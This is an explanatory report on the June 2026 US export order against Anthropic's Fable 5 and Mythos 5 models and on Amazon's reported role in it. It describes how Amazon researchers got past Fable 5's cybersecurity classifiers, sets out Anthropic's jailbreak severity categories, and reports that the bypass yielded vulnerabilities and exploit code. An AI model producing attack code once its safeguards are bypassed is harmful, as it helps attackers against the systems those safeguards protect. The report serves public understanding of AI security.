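# How Amazon, Anthropic and the US government answered the reports that Andy Jassy helped trigger the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos models

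## What was reported about Jassy, and what a reader needs to know first

On June 13, 2026, The Information, The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Axios reported that Amazon had gone to senior Trump administration officials with security concerns about the newest models from Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI systems. Three of the four named Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as the person who raised them. The evening before, the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had switched both off for all its customers, including Americans. If the reports were right, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had helped cause the shutdown of the most capable model Anthropic had ever sold to the public.

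### The June 13 reports

The Information, a technology news site, published the story first. It cited two people familiar with the conversations between Jassy and the officials, according to GeekWire, a Seattle outlet that compared the coverage the following Monday. Sultan, in Reuters' *Amazon CEO raised concerns about Anthropic AI models before Trump crackdown*, relayed the story in a sentence and wrote that the agency could not immediately verify it. Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, then attributed the claim to one person familiar with the matter, before Amazon had answered questions. A fuller version, Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), included Amazon's answer, which confirmed nothing.

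In all three versions, Reuters wrote that Jassy was "among tech leaders" who had raised concerns about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. That wording leaves open whether the group's concerns led to the order. Reuters came closest to a causal claim in the fuller version, where it wrote that Jassy's involvement "sheds light on" the shutdown.

The Wall Street Journal gave more detail and made a stronger claim. In the long extract in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*, the Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that conversations between Jassy and officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had prompted the decision. The sources said Jassy told the officials that Amazon researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to give them information that could aid cyberattacks and that the model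 was supposed to withhold. For the government's side, the Journal cited administration officials and a senior White House official, all unnamed.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* attributes the actions it describes to Amazon and does not mention Jassy. Axios, citing "sources familiar", reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night, June 11, to share a report on how its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies, which Axios did not identify, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. GeekWire repeated the figure but counted Amazon as one of the five.

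The first accounts agreed that Amazon had talked to the government but differed on how much that mattered. Saying that Jassy "prompted" or "triggered" the order implies that it would not have come without him, while saying that he was one of several executives who raised concerns does not. The stronger wording spread faster. On the same day, The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) relied on the Journal's story but called Jassy "the source of security concerns" behind the shutdown, rather than one of several worried executives.

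The most specific account of Jassy's role came five days later in the business magazine Fortune. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cited two sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy brought up his researchers' findings on a June 11 call with White House officials, which had been arranged earlier and was about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent directly, and he did the same day.

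Nobody spoke on the record about Jassy's conversations in any of the four newsrooms' stories, so a reader cannot tell whether the reports are independent or whether the same two or three people talked to several reporters. Still, Axios had sources both in the administration and at Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan had sources close to Amazon, so the accounts do not all come from one side. The claim that Amazon took its finding to the government is about as well supported as anonymous sourcing allows. The claim that this caused the order is weaker, because it depends on someone knowing what officials would have done without the call.

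### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. In its launch post, Anthropic described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

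The reason for the split goes back to April, when Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it generally because it was so good at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker can use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually hard to break into, for 27 years. The model could also write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for many of the vulnerabilities with almost no human help.

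Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By June it had extended access to about 150 more, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

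Fable 5 therefore gave anyone with an account access to a model of this class, and only the safeguards kept ordinary users from the hacking capabilities that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too risky to release without safeguards, so if people could easily get round them, the public version might carry much the same risk.

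### Classifiers and jailbreaks

The most relevant safeguard here is the safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks the main model's incoming requests and its answers, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user got a notice. The classifiers also covered biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

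Dangerous requests are hard to separate from harmless ones because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. A request to build a chain of exploits is plainly dangerous, but a request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code could come from a criminal or from the programmer who wrote it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had set the classifiers to block both kinds of request, along with some that were probably harmless, which it called a safety margin. Blocking these extra requests annoys legitimate users but makes a dangerous request less likely to get through.

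A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it produces output its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach:

- A minor jailbreak gets the user into the safety margin, or sometimes into the ambiguous territory beyond it, but not to the core harmful behaviour.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific harmful behaviour and nothing else.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviours with one technique.

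This scale is useful, but it is Anthropic's own, and the company published it on June 30, after more than two weeks of argument over which kind of jailbreak Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the night of the order, distinguishes only universal jailbreaks from all others. The industry had no agreed measure of severity, as Anthropic acknowledged, and neither did governments.

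No one had promised that Fable 5 was unbreakable. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for holes, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in only a brief initial testing window. Anthropic disclosed both results on launch day and said that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. News that somebody had found a jailbreak within three days was therefore no great surprise, and its importance depended on how much the jailbreak unlocked.

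### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology may leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs the main US system for commercial technology. The June 12 order applied that system to Anthropic by letter. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarises the order as a licence requirement for any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

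The export order also affected users inside the United States, because American law recognises "deemed exports". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* defines these as sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person who is inside the country. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, giving the technology to a foreigner in the United States may count as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a German colleague on a work visa may, in law, have exported it to Germany. The rule does not apply when the recipient is a permanent resident or naturalised citizen.

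On the government's reading, if a Canadian student opened Fable 5 in a Boston library, that would count as an export to Canada. To comply while keeping the model running, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality before answering. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic explained afterwards that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Herrera and Nolan noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also warned of criminal and civil penalties.

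Business customers made it harder still, because many had built Claude into their own software. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through an internal tool or an automated agent without logging in to Anthropic. Checking the customer's identity would not have been enough, since any of its staff might be using the model.

The order also affected Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign-born. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters that it "even bans Canadians and Brits employed at Anthropic" from research and development. He described the order as badly thought out.

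The government did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic shut them out because it could not separate them from other users. This was a problem even for Mythos 5, because the few organisations approved to use it also employ foreigners. When the Commerce Department partly relented on June 26, the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) covered a list of approved organisations "and their foreign national employees", and separately Anthropic's own foreign staff. Otherwise, the approved organisations would have had to separate their workers by nationality.

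### What Amazon had at stake

Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the spring of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that Amazon was investing another $5 billion and had agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. That brought the amount already invested to $13 billion, the figure Herrera and Nolan gave in June as a minimum. Anthropic had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed to go public.

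Under the April agreement, Anthropic committed an even larger sum to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity. Anthropic called AWS its primary training and cloud provider. Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, and over 100,000 customers used Claude through Bedrock, the AWS service that rents out AI models. AWS was also one of the first Glasswing partners, so Amazon had been using Anthropic's most dangerous models for defensive work since April. Amazon also sells its own AI models, called Nova, which compete with Claude.

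Amazon had conflicting interests in the shutdown. It lost as an investor and a reseller, and a spokesperson referred The Next Web to an AWS status notice confirming that the shutdown had affected Amazon's own cloud platform. It might have gained something as a rival developer, though hardly enough to outweigh a stake of that size. It also hosts computer systems for many companies and public agencies, so it had an ordinary reason to worry about a public model that could help people break into them. Axios asked why Amazon would strike "such a disruptive blow" against a company it had invested in. The financial ties make that a fair question, but they do not establish a motive, and they fit an honest security warning at least as well as a hostile one.

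### Main dates in 2026

- June 9: Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- June 11: Jassy speaks to White House officials and to Bessent.
- June 12: The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic takes both models offline.
- June 13: The first reports of Amazon's role appear.
- June 26: The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for listed organisations.
- June 30: The government lifts the controls on both models.
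- July 1: Fable 5 returns to the public.

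## Amazon's answer: neither confirmed nor denied

Amazon answered the June 13 reports with two sentences from an unnamed spokesperson. The first described the company as a leading cloud provider with many customers in business and government, and added that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks." The second read: "When they occur, we don't share the details of these discussions." Axios and Reuters had the statement that weekend, and GeekWire received the same wording the following Monday. Herrera and Nolan were still quoting it on June 18, when Fable 5 had been offline for six days.

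Neither sentence of Amazon's statement contains the words Anthropic, Fable or Jassy. Taken literally, the statement leaves open whether Jassy called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent or anyone else about the jailbreak, what he said if he did, whether Amazon handed over a document, and whether anyone at the company wanted the government to act.

Saying that governments "seek" Amazon's counsel implies that governments start the conversation and Amazon responds. Anyone reading this under a headline about Jassy's calls will conclude that officials had asked Amazon about Fable 5, which Amazon did not say.

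News outlets disagreed about how much Amazon's spokesperson had conceded. Sultan and colleagues wrote that Amazon did not confirm whether it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models. A Miami Herald story said the spokesperson had confirmed "the broad shape of the story", which overstates what the spokesperson said. Moneywise's *Amazon CEO reportedly flagged Anthropic's new AI models as a security threat* was closer to the statement, reporting that Amazon acknowledged that governments sometimes ask for its views but did not confirm the details of any conversation.

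Amazon did not deny the story either, which is only weak evidence that the calls took place. If the story was false, Amazon had an obvious reason to deny it, since the reports made it look as if it had turned on a company whose models it sells. But a firm that never discusses its talks with governments would decline to comment whether or not the story was true. Better evidence came on June 30, when Anthropic wrote, without mentioning Jassy, that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers before issuing the order.

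### Whether Amazon volunteered the finding

People close to Amazon told reporters more than the spokesperson did, and their accounts differed. Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours...* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cited three unnamed officials who said that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House on Thursday, June 11. It added in parentheses that, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, the company was responding to an administration request for feedback.

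The two people familiar with Amazon who spoke to Herrera and Nolan at Fortune described a more accidental disclosure, in which Jassy mentioned a finding during a call about another matter. They said that when he later spoke to Bessent, he stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

Both versions could be true in two ways. Officials may have asked Amazon for its views on the new model earlier in the week, as they might well ask a Glasswing partner that was also selling it, and Jassy may have answered on his next call with them. Or the request may be the one in Fortune's own account. There, Jassy mentioned the finding and the officials asked him to tell Bessent, which would make his conversation with Bessent a response to a request. The versions contradict each other only if Politico's source meant that officials prompted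 the first mention of the jailbreak and Fortune's sources meant that nobody prompted it.

The second way needs fewer assumptions, because Politico's officials and Fortune's sources all say Jassy raised the issue, and only one person says the government asked first. So Amazon probably volunteered the finding, and officials then wanted to hear more. If so, the spokesperson's line about governments seeking counsel was generally true but misleading about this case.

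Both versions come from people on or near Amazon's side, and both favor the company, since answering a question or mentioning something in passing looks better than informing on a partner.

The passing mention is a little hard to reconcile with Axios's account that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. Amazon most likely had several contacts with officials in one day: the scheduled call, the conversation with Bessent, and the delivery of the document. However casually Jassy first raised the subject, someone at Amazon had written up the finding within two days of Fable 5's launch, and someone chose to send it.

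Nobody has established whether Amazon tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down...*, wrote on June 14 that this was unclear. Four days later Herrera and Nolan described the researchers as stress-testing the model and mentioned no request. Amazon hardly needed one, because it sold the model. At launch, it had told its cloud customers that Fable 5 came with "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use".

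The order applied only to Anthropic's models. If Jassy's concern also covered other labs' models, as Fortune's two sources said, he raised a problem with the whole industry and the government acted against one company. Amazon would prefer that version, but it rests on those two sources. An Axios newsletter described the concern he took to Bessent as one about Anthropic's most powerful models, and Reuters used similar words.

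### Whether Amazon warned Anthropic first

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's product usually tell the company first and allow time for a fix. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon "promptly" told Anthropic, but they cited no source for this. They cited the two people familiar with Amazon only in the next sentence, about Jassy's call. The claim may come from those two or from someone else among the more than half a dozen people Fortune interviewed.

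Herrera and Nolan did not date the warning either, but their story mentions it before Jassy's call. Even if it came first, Anthropic had at most two days' notice, because Fable 5 came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to the White House on Thursday.

The opposite idea, that Amazon went to Washington without telling Anthropic, has even less evidence to support it. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon's CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* comes close to suggesting this with the word "tattling", but cites nobody on whether Anthropic already knew.

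Anthropic's account of June 12 fits either version. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. about a national security threat but gave no details, and that Anthropic "immediately sought to understand the specific nature of the threat". If Anthropic already had Amazon's report, it might have guessed what the call was about, or it might have considered the finding minor and not connected it with national security.

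By that evening Anthropic knew enough about the bypass to write publicly that it had turned up only minor flaws, which other models could also find. By the weekend it had a copy of the report to show Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. Neither fact shows when Anthropic was first warned, because officials could have told it the details on the Friday. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic didn't say when it received the report, and it neither thanked Amazon for an early warning nor complained of not getting one. Fortune's claim is plausible, but Fortune made it in a single sentence and gave no source.

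### What Amazon did next

Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon stepped back from the negotiations between Anthropic and the government after the order was issued. One Amazon engineer told them that some employees were joking that their company had "snitched", while others were sorry they had never got to use Fable 5.

According to Anthropic, Amazon was among the partners that spent the following two weeks reviewing the report and its evidence. Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote on June 30 that Amazon's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, had also worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections.

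Her post, AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, is the fullest statement that a named Amazon executive published about Fable 5 at the time. Herzog told customers that the model would be available again the next day, but she didn't explain why it had become unavailable or mention Jassy, the Amazon report or the order. She did praise Anthropic's transparency, and she came closer to a confirmation than the spokesperson did by referring readers to *Redeploying Fable 5*, which includes the Amazon report in Anthropic's account of what led to the order.

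Amazon also joined Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners in helping Anthropic draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the June 30 proposal, a jailbreak gets a score on each of four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that already exist, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
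- Ease of weaponization is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

The first criterion directly concerns the disagreement over Amazon's finding, since Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same work. Herzog called the proposal a "first structure" for rating such problems and responding to them. Jassy had no such structure to use when he described the jailbreak to officials.

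The commercial partnership survived. In September, AWS (2026) began offering Fable 5.1, a successor model, and announced safeguards it had built with Anthropic. The safeguards were intended to let eligible business customers use the model while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control.

### Jassy in public

Jassy had at least two good opportunities to discuss the episode that summer. The first came on a trip to India, while both models were still offline. In an interview that CNBC-TV18 released on June 25 as *Amazon Doubles Down On India* (2026), he announced another $13 billion of investment in the country and talked about cloud growth and fast deliveries.

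The channel released another version three days later, *AI Will Replace Some Jobs, But Create New Ones Too* (2026). The transcript site CEOInterviews.AI lists twelve questions from it, none of which mentions Anthropic. In the closest one, the interviewer, Shereen Bhan, asked whether it was a risk that more and more governments were looking at sovereignty. As Nolan had reported, politicians in France and Britain were by then citing the Fable 5 shutdown as a reason not to depend on American AI. The site's summary of Jassy's answers covers investment, deliveries, exports and jobs, but does not mention Anthropic.

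Jassy had a second opportunity to address the reports on the July 30 earnings call. *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, an account of the call in the trade publication CRN, describes Anthropic as a customer for Amazon's Trainium chips, one of the leading labs Amazon wants to match, and the source of a large investment gain. Jassy said Amazon would keep building its own frontier model and predicted that within a few years at least half a dozen models would be about equally good, and that "one of them will be ours". CRN did not report any comments from him about the order or his conversations with officials.

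CEOInterviews.AI also keeps a list of his appearances, *Andrew Jassy*, and none of its descriptions mentions the episode. The list ends with the July call, so it doesn't cover anything he may have said on the autumn one. Through the end of July, there is no sign that Jassy discussed the reported calls in public, and Herzog is the only Amazon executive on record about Fable 5's return.

### Possible motives

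Concern for cloud customers is the suggested motive with the most evidence. Before June, when AWS announced the earlier Mythos Preview to its customers, it wrote that it and Anthropic were taking a "deliberately cautious approach to release", starting with companies critical to the internet and the maintainers of widely used open-source software.

Herzog took the same position on June 30, writing that AWS considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" and that the most important purpose of the guardrails was to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research. The earlier announcement is better evidence because her post came after the fact, when Amazon had something to justify. Amazon's own decision to sell Fable 5 and advertise its safeguards fits badly with that position. But a company that had just vouched for those safeguards had good reason to be alarmed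 when its own researchers got past them.

Government business is a weaker explanation. Amazon sells cloud services to public agencies, and its spokesperson mentioned public sector customers. A contractor in that position would not want officials to learn later that it had kept quiet about a flaw in a model it hosted. Herrera and Nolan also thought it almost certain that Jassy knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. But this motive is inferred from Amazon's position, and neither they nor Politico cited anyone who said Jassy was thinking about contracts.

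Amazon and Anthropic had competing commercial interests, but any link between those and Jassy's call is speculation. Gizmodo pointed out that less than a month after taking Amazon's money in April, Anthropic reportedly committed to spending $200 billion on Google's cloud services and made a deal to rent SpaceX's Colossus data centre. Google's AI chips compete with Amazon's for customers like Anthropic. Amazon was also developing AI agents that find and patch software vulnerabilities, a job for which Anthropic was promoting its newest models. Gizmodo doubted that Amazon expected to win a market by briefly blocking Anthropic, and suggested the call may instead have been a "warning shot" at a partner.

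Hurting Anthropic would have put Amazon's own money at risk. Moneywise cited an estimate that Amazon's stake was worth more than $74 billion on paper, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) later reported that Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, primarily from its investments in Anthropic. If Jassy was annoyed about cloud contracts, he had less expensive ways to show it.

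That argument only works if Jassy foresaw the shutdown, and Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he did. The order was the first of its kind, so he may have expected officials only to press Anthropic for a quick fix. In that case, he would have thought he was risking very little, and we can't infer his motive for speaking up from the size of Amazon's stake.

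## Anthropic's answer: disputing the order, then naming Amazon's report

Amazon said almost nothing about the episode, but Anthropic argued its case in public from the first evening. It disputed the order, denied some of what officials were telling reporters, and told Axios that the government had approved Fable 5 before the launch, a claim it left out of both of its published statements. It did not name Amazon until June 30, after the government had lifted the controls.

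### The statement of June 12

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and answered it that night. Anthropic wrote that officials had not explained their national security concern in the letter and had given the company only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's source code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It wrote that other public models could also find them without any bypass.

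Anthropic also challenged the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so if one such jailbreak justifies recalling a model, no leading developer can release a new one. That follows only if officials would treat a narrow jailbreak of any company's model the same way. An administration official told Axios that they would not, because no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. On that view, the order would threaten other developers only once their models passed that bar.

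Anthropic replied that the underlying model's abilities did not matter as long as the safeguards kept most of them out of reach. With the safeguards in place, it wrote, Fable 5 was about as risky as models already on the market. The two sides therefore disagreed about how much this jailbreak had unlocked. To catch the jailbreaks that got through, Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it admitted was hurting it with customers.

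Having called for strong regulation for years, Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the procedure. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and wrote that the order did not meet that standard. It complied anyway, apologised to customers and called the affair a misunderstanding.

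Anthropic did not name Amazon in the statement, but wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. If officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, it must have got the report from someone else, most likely Amazon, whose researchers wrote it. This supports Fortune's unsourced claim that Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, but doesn't show that Amazon did so before Jassy spoke to the White House.

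It also means that Anthropic probably knew the report was Amazon's when it left the name out. Anthropic has not explained the omission. Naming Amazon that night would have meant publicly blaming a major investor and its main cloud provider before any newspaper had done so, and while Anthropic was still guessing at the reason for the order.

### The details promised within 24 hours

Anthropic promised in the same statement to share more details "over the next 24 hours". It does not seem to have published them. The statement's web page still had no update in October, and Anthropic's technical account came out on June 30, eighteen days after the promise.

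Other people made Anthropic's case that weekend. The company gave the Amazon report to security executive Katie Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". A source at Anthropic described the company's arguments to the same reporters.

Anthropic may have gone quiet because arguing in public was doing it harm, though nobody at the company has given this as the reason. Axios' *They screwed us*, a follow-up story from that weekend, reported that the blog post dismissing Amazon's finding had "added fuel to the fire", as had the choice of an outside expert whom the administration regarded as a partisan Democrat. By Sunday, according to Herrera and Nolan, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington to meet White House officials, which gave the company a further reason not to publish another rebuttal.

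### What Anthropic denied

Anthropic most flatly denied a claim about where its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was on Friday, June 12. Two officials told Cai and Haslett that the administration tried to reach him that day and was told he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. "This is absolutely false," an Anthropic spokesperson said.

The spokesperson denied the retreat, but nobody denied that officials had to wait for Amodei. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for him around noon and had him on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that the company offered them other senior leaders in the meantime. Someone may have given officials the retreat as a false excuse, in which case neither side was lying to Politico. The retreat claim matters mainly because it made Anthropic look as if it wasn't taking a security warning seriously,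 which was the administration's main complaint.

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, and that Anthropic bars the use of its products from within China.

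That narrow answer leaves open whether such a group had access and whether officials had raised the matter on another occasion. A source close to Anthropic partly answered the second question, telling Herrera and Nolan that several weeks earlier the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did.

The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before the order, over access by a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. The accounts conflict, and no public document shows which is correct.

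The spokesperson's denial could be accurate even if China was a major reason for the officials' decision. Officials didn't have to tell Anthropic all their reasons, and by Anthropic's account they explained very little in the letter. The denial is therefore good evidence of what officials said on the calls, but not of why they acted.

Officials said Anthropic had refused to deal with the jailbreak, which people close to the company also denied. That dispute depends on the calls of June 12 and the 90-minute deadline that came with them.

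### Whether the government had approved Fable 5

Anthropic and people close to it described the government's part in the launch in three ways, each stronger than the last:

- In its statement of June 12, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.
- A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned June 9 release and that the government "did not object".
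- In its follow-up story, Axios reported that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval to deploy the model.

An agency can help test a model's safeguards, or hear about a release date and say nothing, without approving the release. Axios did not report who gave the approval or in what form. Anthropic was asking for a statutory process, so any approval was presumably informal, perhaps a remark by an official in a meeting. Parts of the government may also have disagreed about the launch. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, wrote that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

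They also described a different approval. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. There is no evidence that anyone confused that decision with one about Fable 5, though it would be easy to do so in a hurried conversation with a reporter.

The main reason to doubt the approval is that Anthropic did not mention it in its June 12 statement. If officials had explicitly cleared the model, that would have been Anthropic's best argument against an order issued three days after the launch. Anthropic also left the approval out on June 30, when it listed the government bodies it had worked with over the previous ten weeks, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The second omission is weaker evidence, because by then Anthropic had a settlement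 to protect.

The evidence indicates that the government knew the launch was coming, helped test the safeguards and said nothing that Anthropic understood as an objection. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that before June 12 officials had given no sign that they considered the export of Fable a national security threat. That would give Anthropic reasonable grounds for complaint, even if the government never explicitly approved the launch.

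### Amazon by name on June 30

Anthropic announced the end of the controls in a short post on X, which the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The company wrote that it had received notice from the Commerce Department and would begin restoring access the next day. In a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic wrote that, before the government issued the order, it had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, quoted that sentence in its summary.

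Anthropic introduced this passage as an account of the events that led to the order, so it confirmed that the report played a part. It did not mention Jassy or any call, or say how the government learned of the report. Someone who had read nothing else might suppose that officials had found it themselves. The omission is weak evidence about Jassy either way, because Anthropic had not been on his calls and may have known only what the newspapers reported about them. It was also still working with Amazon and had little to gain from bringing them up.

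The two statements differ in other ways as well:

| | June 12 | June 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the bypass | Not named | Amazon researchers |
| What Fable 5 produced | A few minor, already known vulnerabilities | A number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one |
| Whether weaker or rival models could do the same | Yes | Yes, after tests on more models |
| What Anthropic did about the bypass | Nothing announced | Trained a new classifier to block it |
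| The government's conduct | A misunderstanding, and not a fair process | "A constructive resolution", with no direct criticism |
| What the law should provide | A statutory process for blocking unsafe models | Strong regulation, applied equally to all frontier developers |

The exploit code is the most important difference from Anthropic's June 12 description, which was of a model that found and fixed flaws, as a defender would want. Code that shows how to use a flaw is closer to an attack, although Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including its small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

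Anthropic did not explain why it had first left out the code. It may have learned of the code only during the two-week review. But on June 12 it had already read a report that it took to be the basis of the order, and on June 30 it described the code as part of what Amazon's researchers had reported. Unless it first saw an earlier or shorter version, it told customers only the milder part of the finding that night. This is a reason to treat the June 12 description as advocacy, though Anthropic's view of the danger could still be right.

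Anthropic's view of the safeguards also shifted slightly. On the June 12 calls, its officials argued that the jailbreak did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios. By June 30, the company was calling the behaviour a borderline case that fell within its safety margin. It maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

Anthropic also did not give up its position on the law. It no longer warned that the government's standard would halt all new releases, but it made much the same complaint in less accusatory terms by saying that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. Its call for rules that apply equally to all developers can also be read as a mild protest, since the order had applied to only one company.

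The post is friendly towards Amazon. Anthropic named the company among its partners and closed by thanking "the researchers and industry partners" who had helped to bring the models back, which includes Amazon without singling it out. When it published the post, Anthropic was still waiting for permission to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, so it would have been an odd time to reopen an argument with Amazon or the government.

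### What Anthropic's executives said

Anthropic's executives spoke in public while the models were offline, but not about Amazon. At the G7 summit in France on June 17, with President Trump in the room, Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. In Seoul, Chris Cauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, told reporters he was very confident the models would be back within days. Herrera and Nolan, who reported both remarks, also quoted a spokesperson as saying the two sides were working quickly to resolve the issue.

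Neither Amodei nor any other Anthropic executive appears to have commented publicly on Jassy's call since then.

### The share-offering prospectus

Anthropic next had to describe the order in writing when it prepared to sell shares. An American company going public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, that warns investors about the main risks to its business. The company can be sued if the document is misleading, so its lawyers check every sentence.

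*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, describes Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw before it was public. In the prospectus, Anthropic listed the June restrictions and the shutdown among its examples of government actions that could hurt its business. It warned investors that similar actions could happen again and could seriously damage its reputation, whatever the outcome.

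Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on October 26. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic listed the possible return of the export controls among its open problems with Washington, along with a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and its court fight with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, wrote that in August a district court found the government's actions in that dispute retaliatory, and that in September an appeals panel upheld the label.

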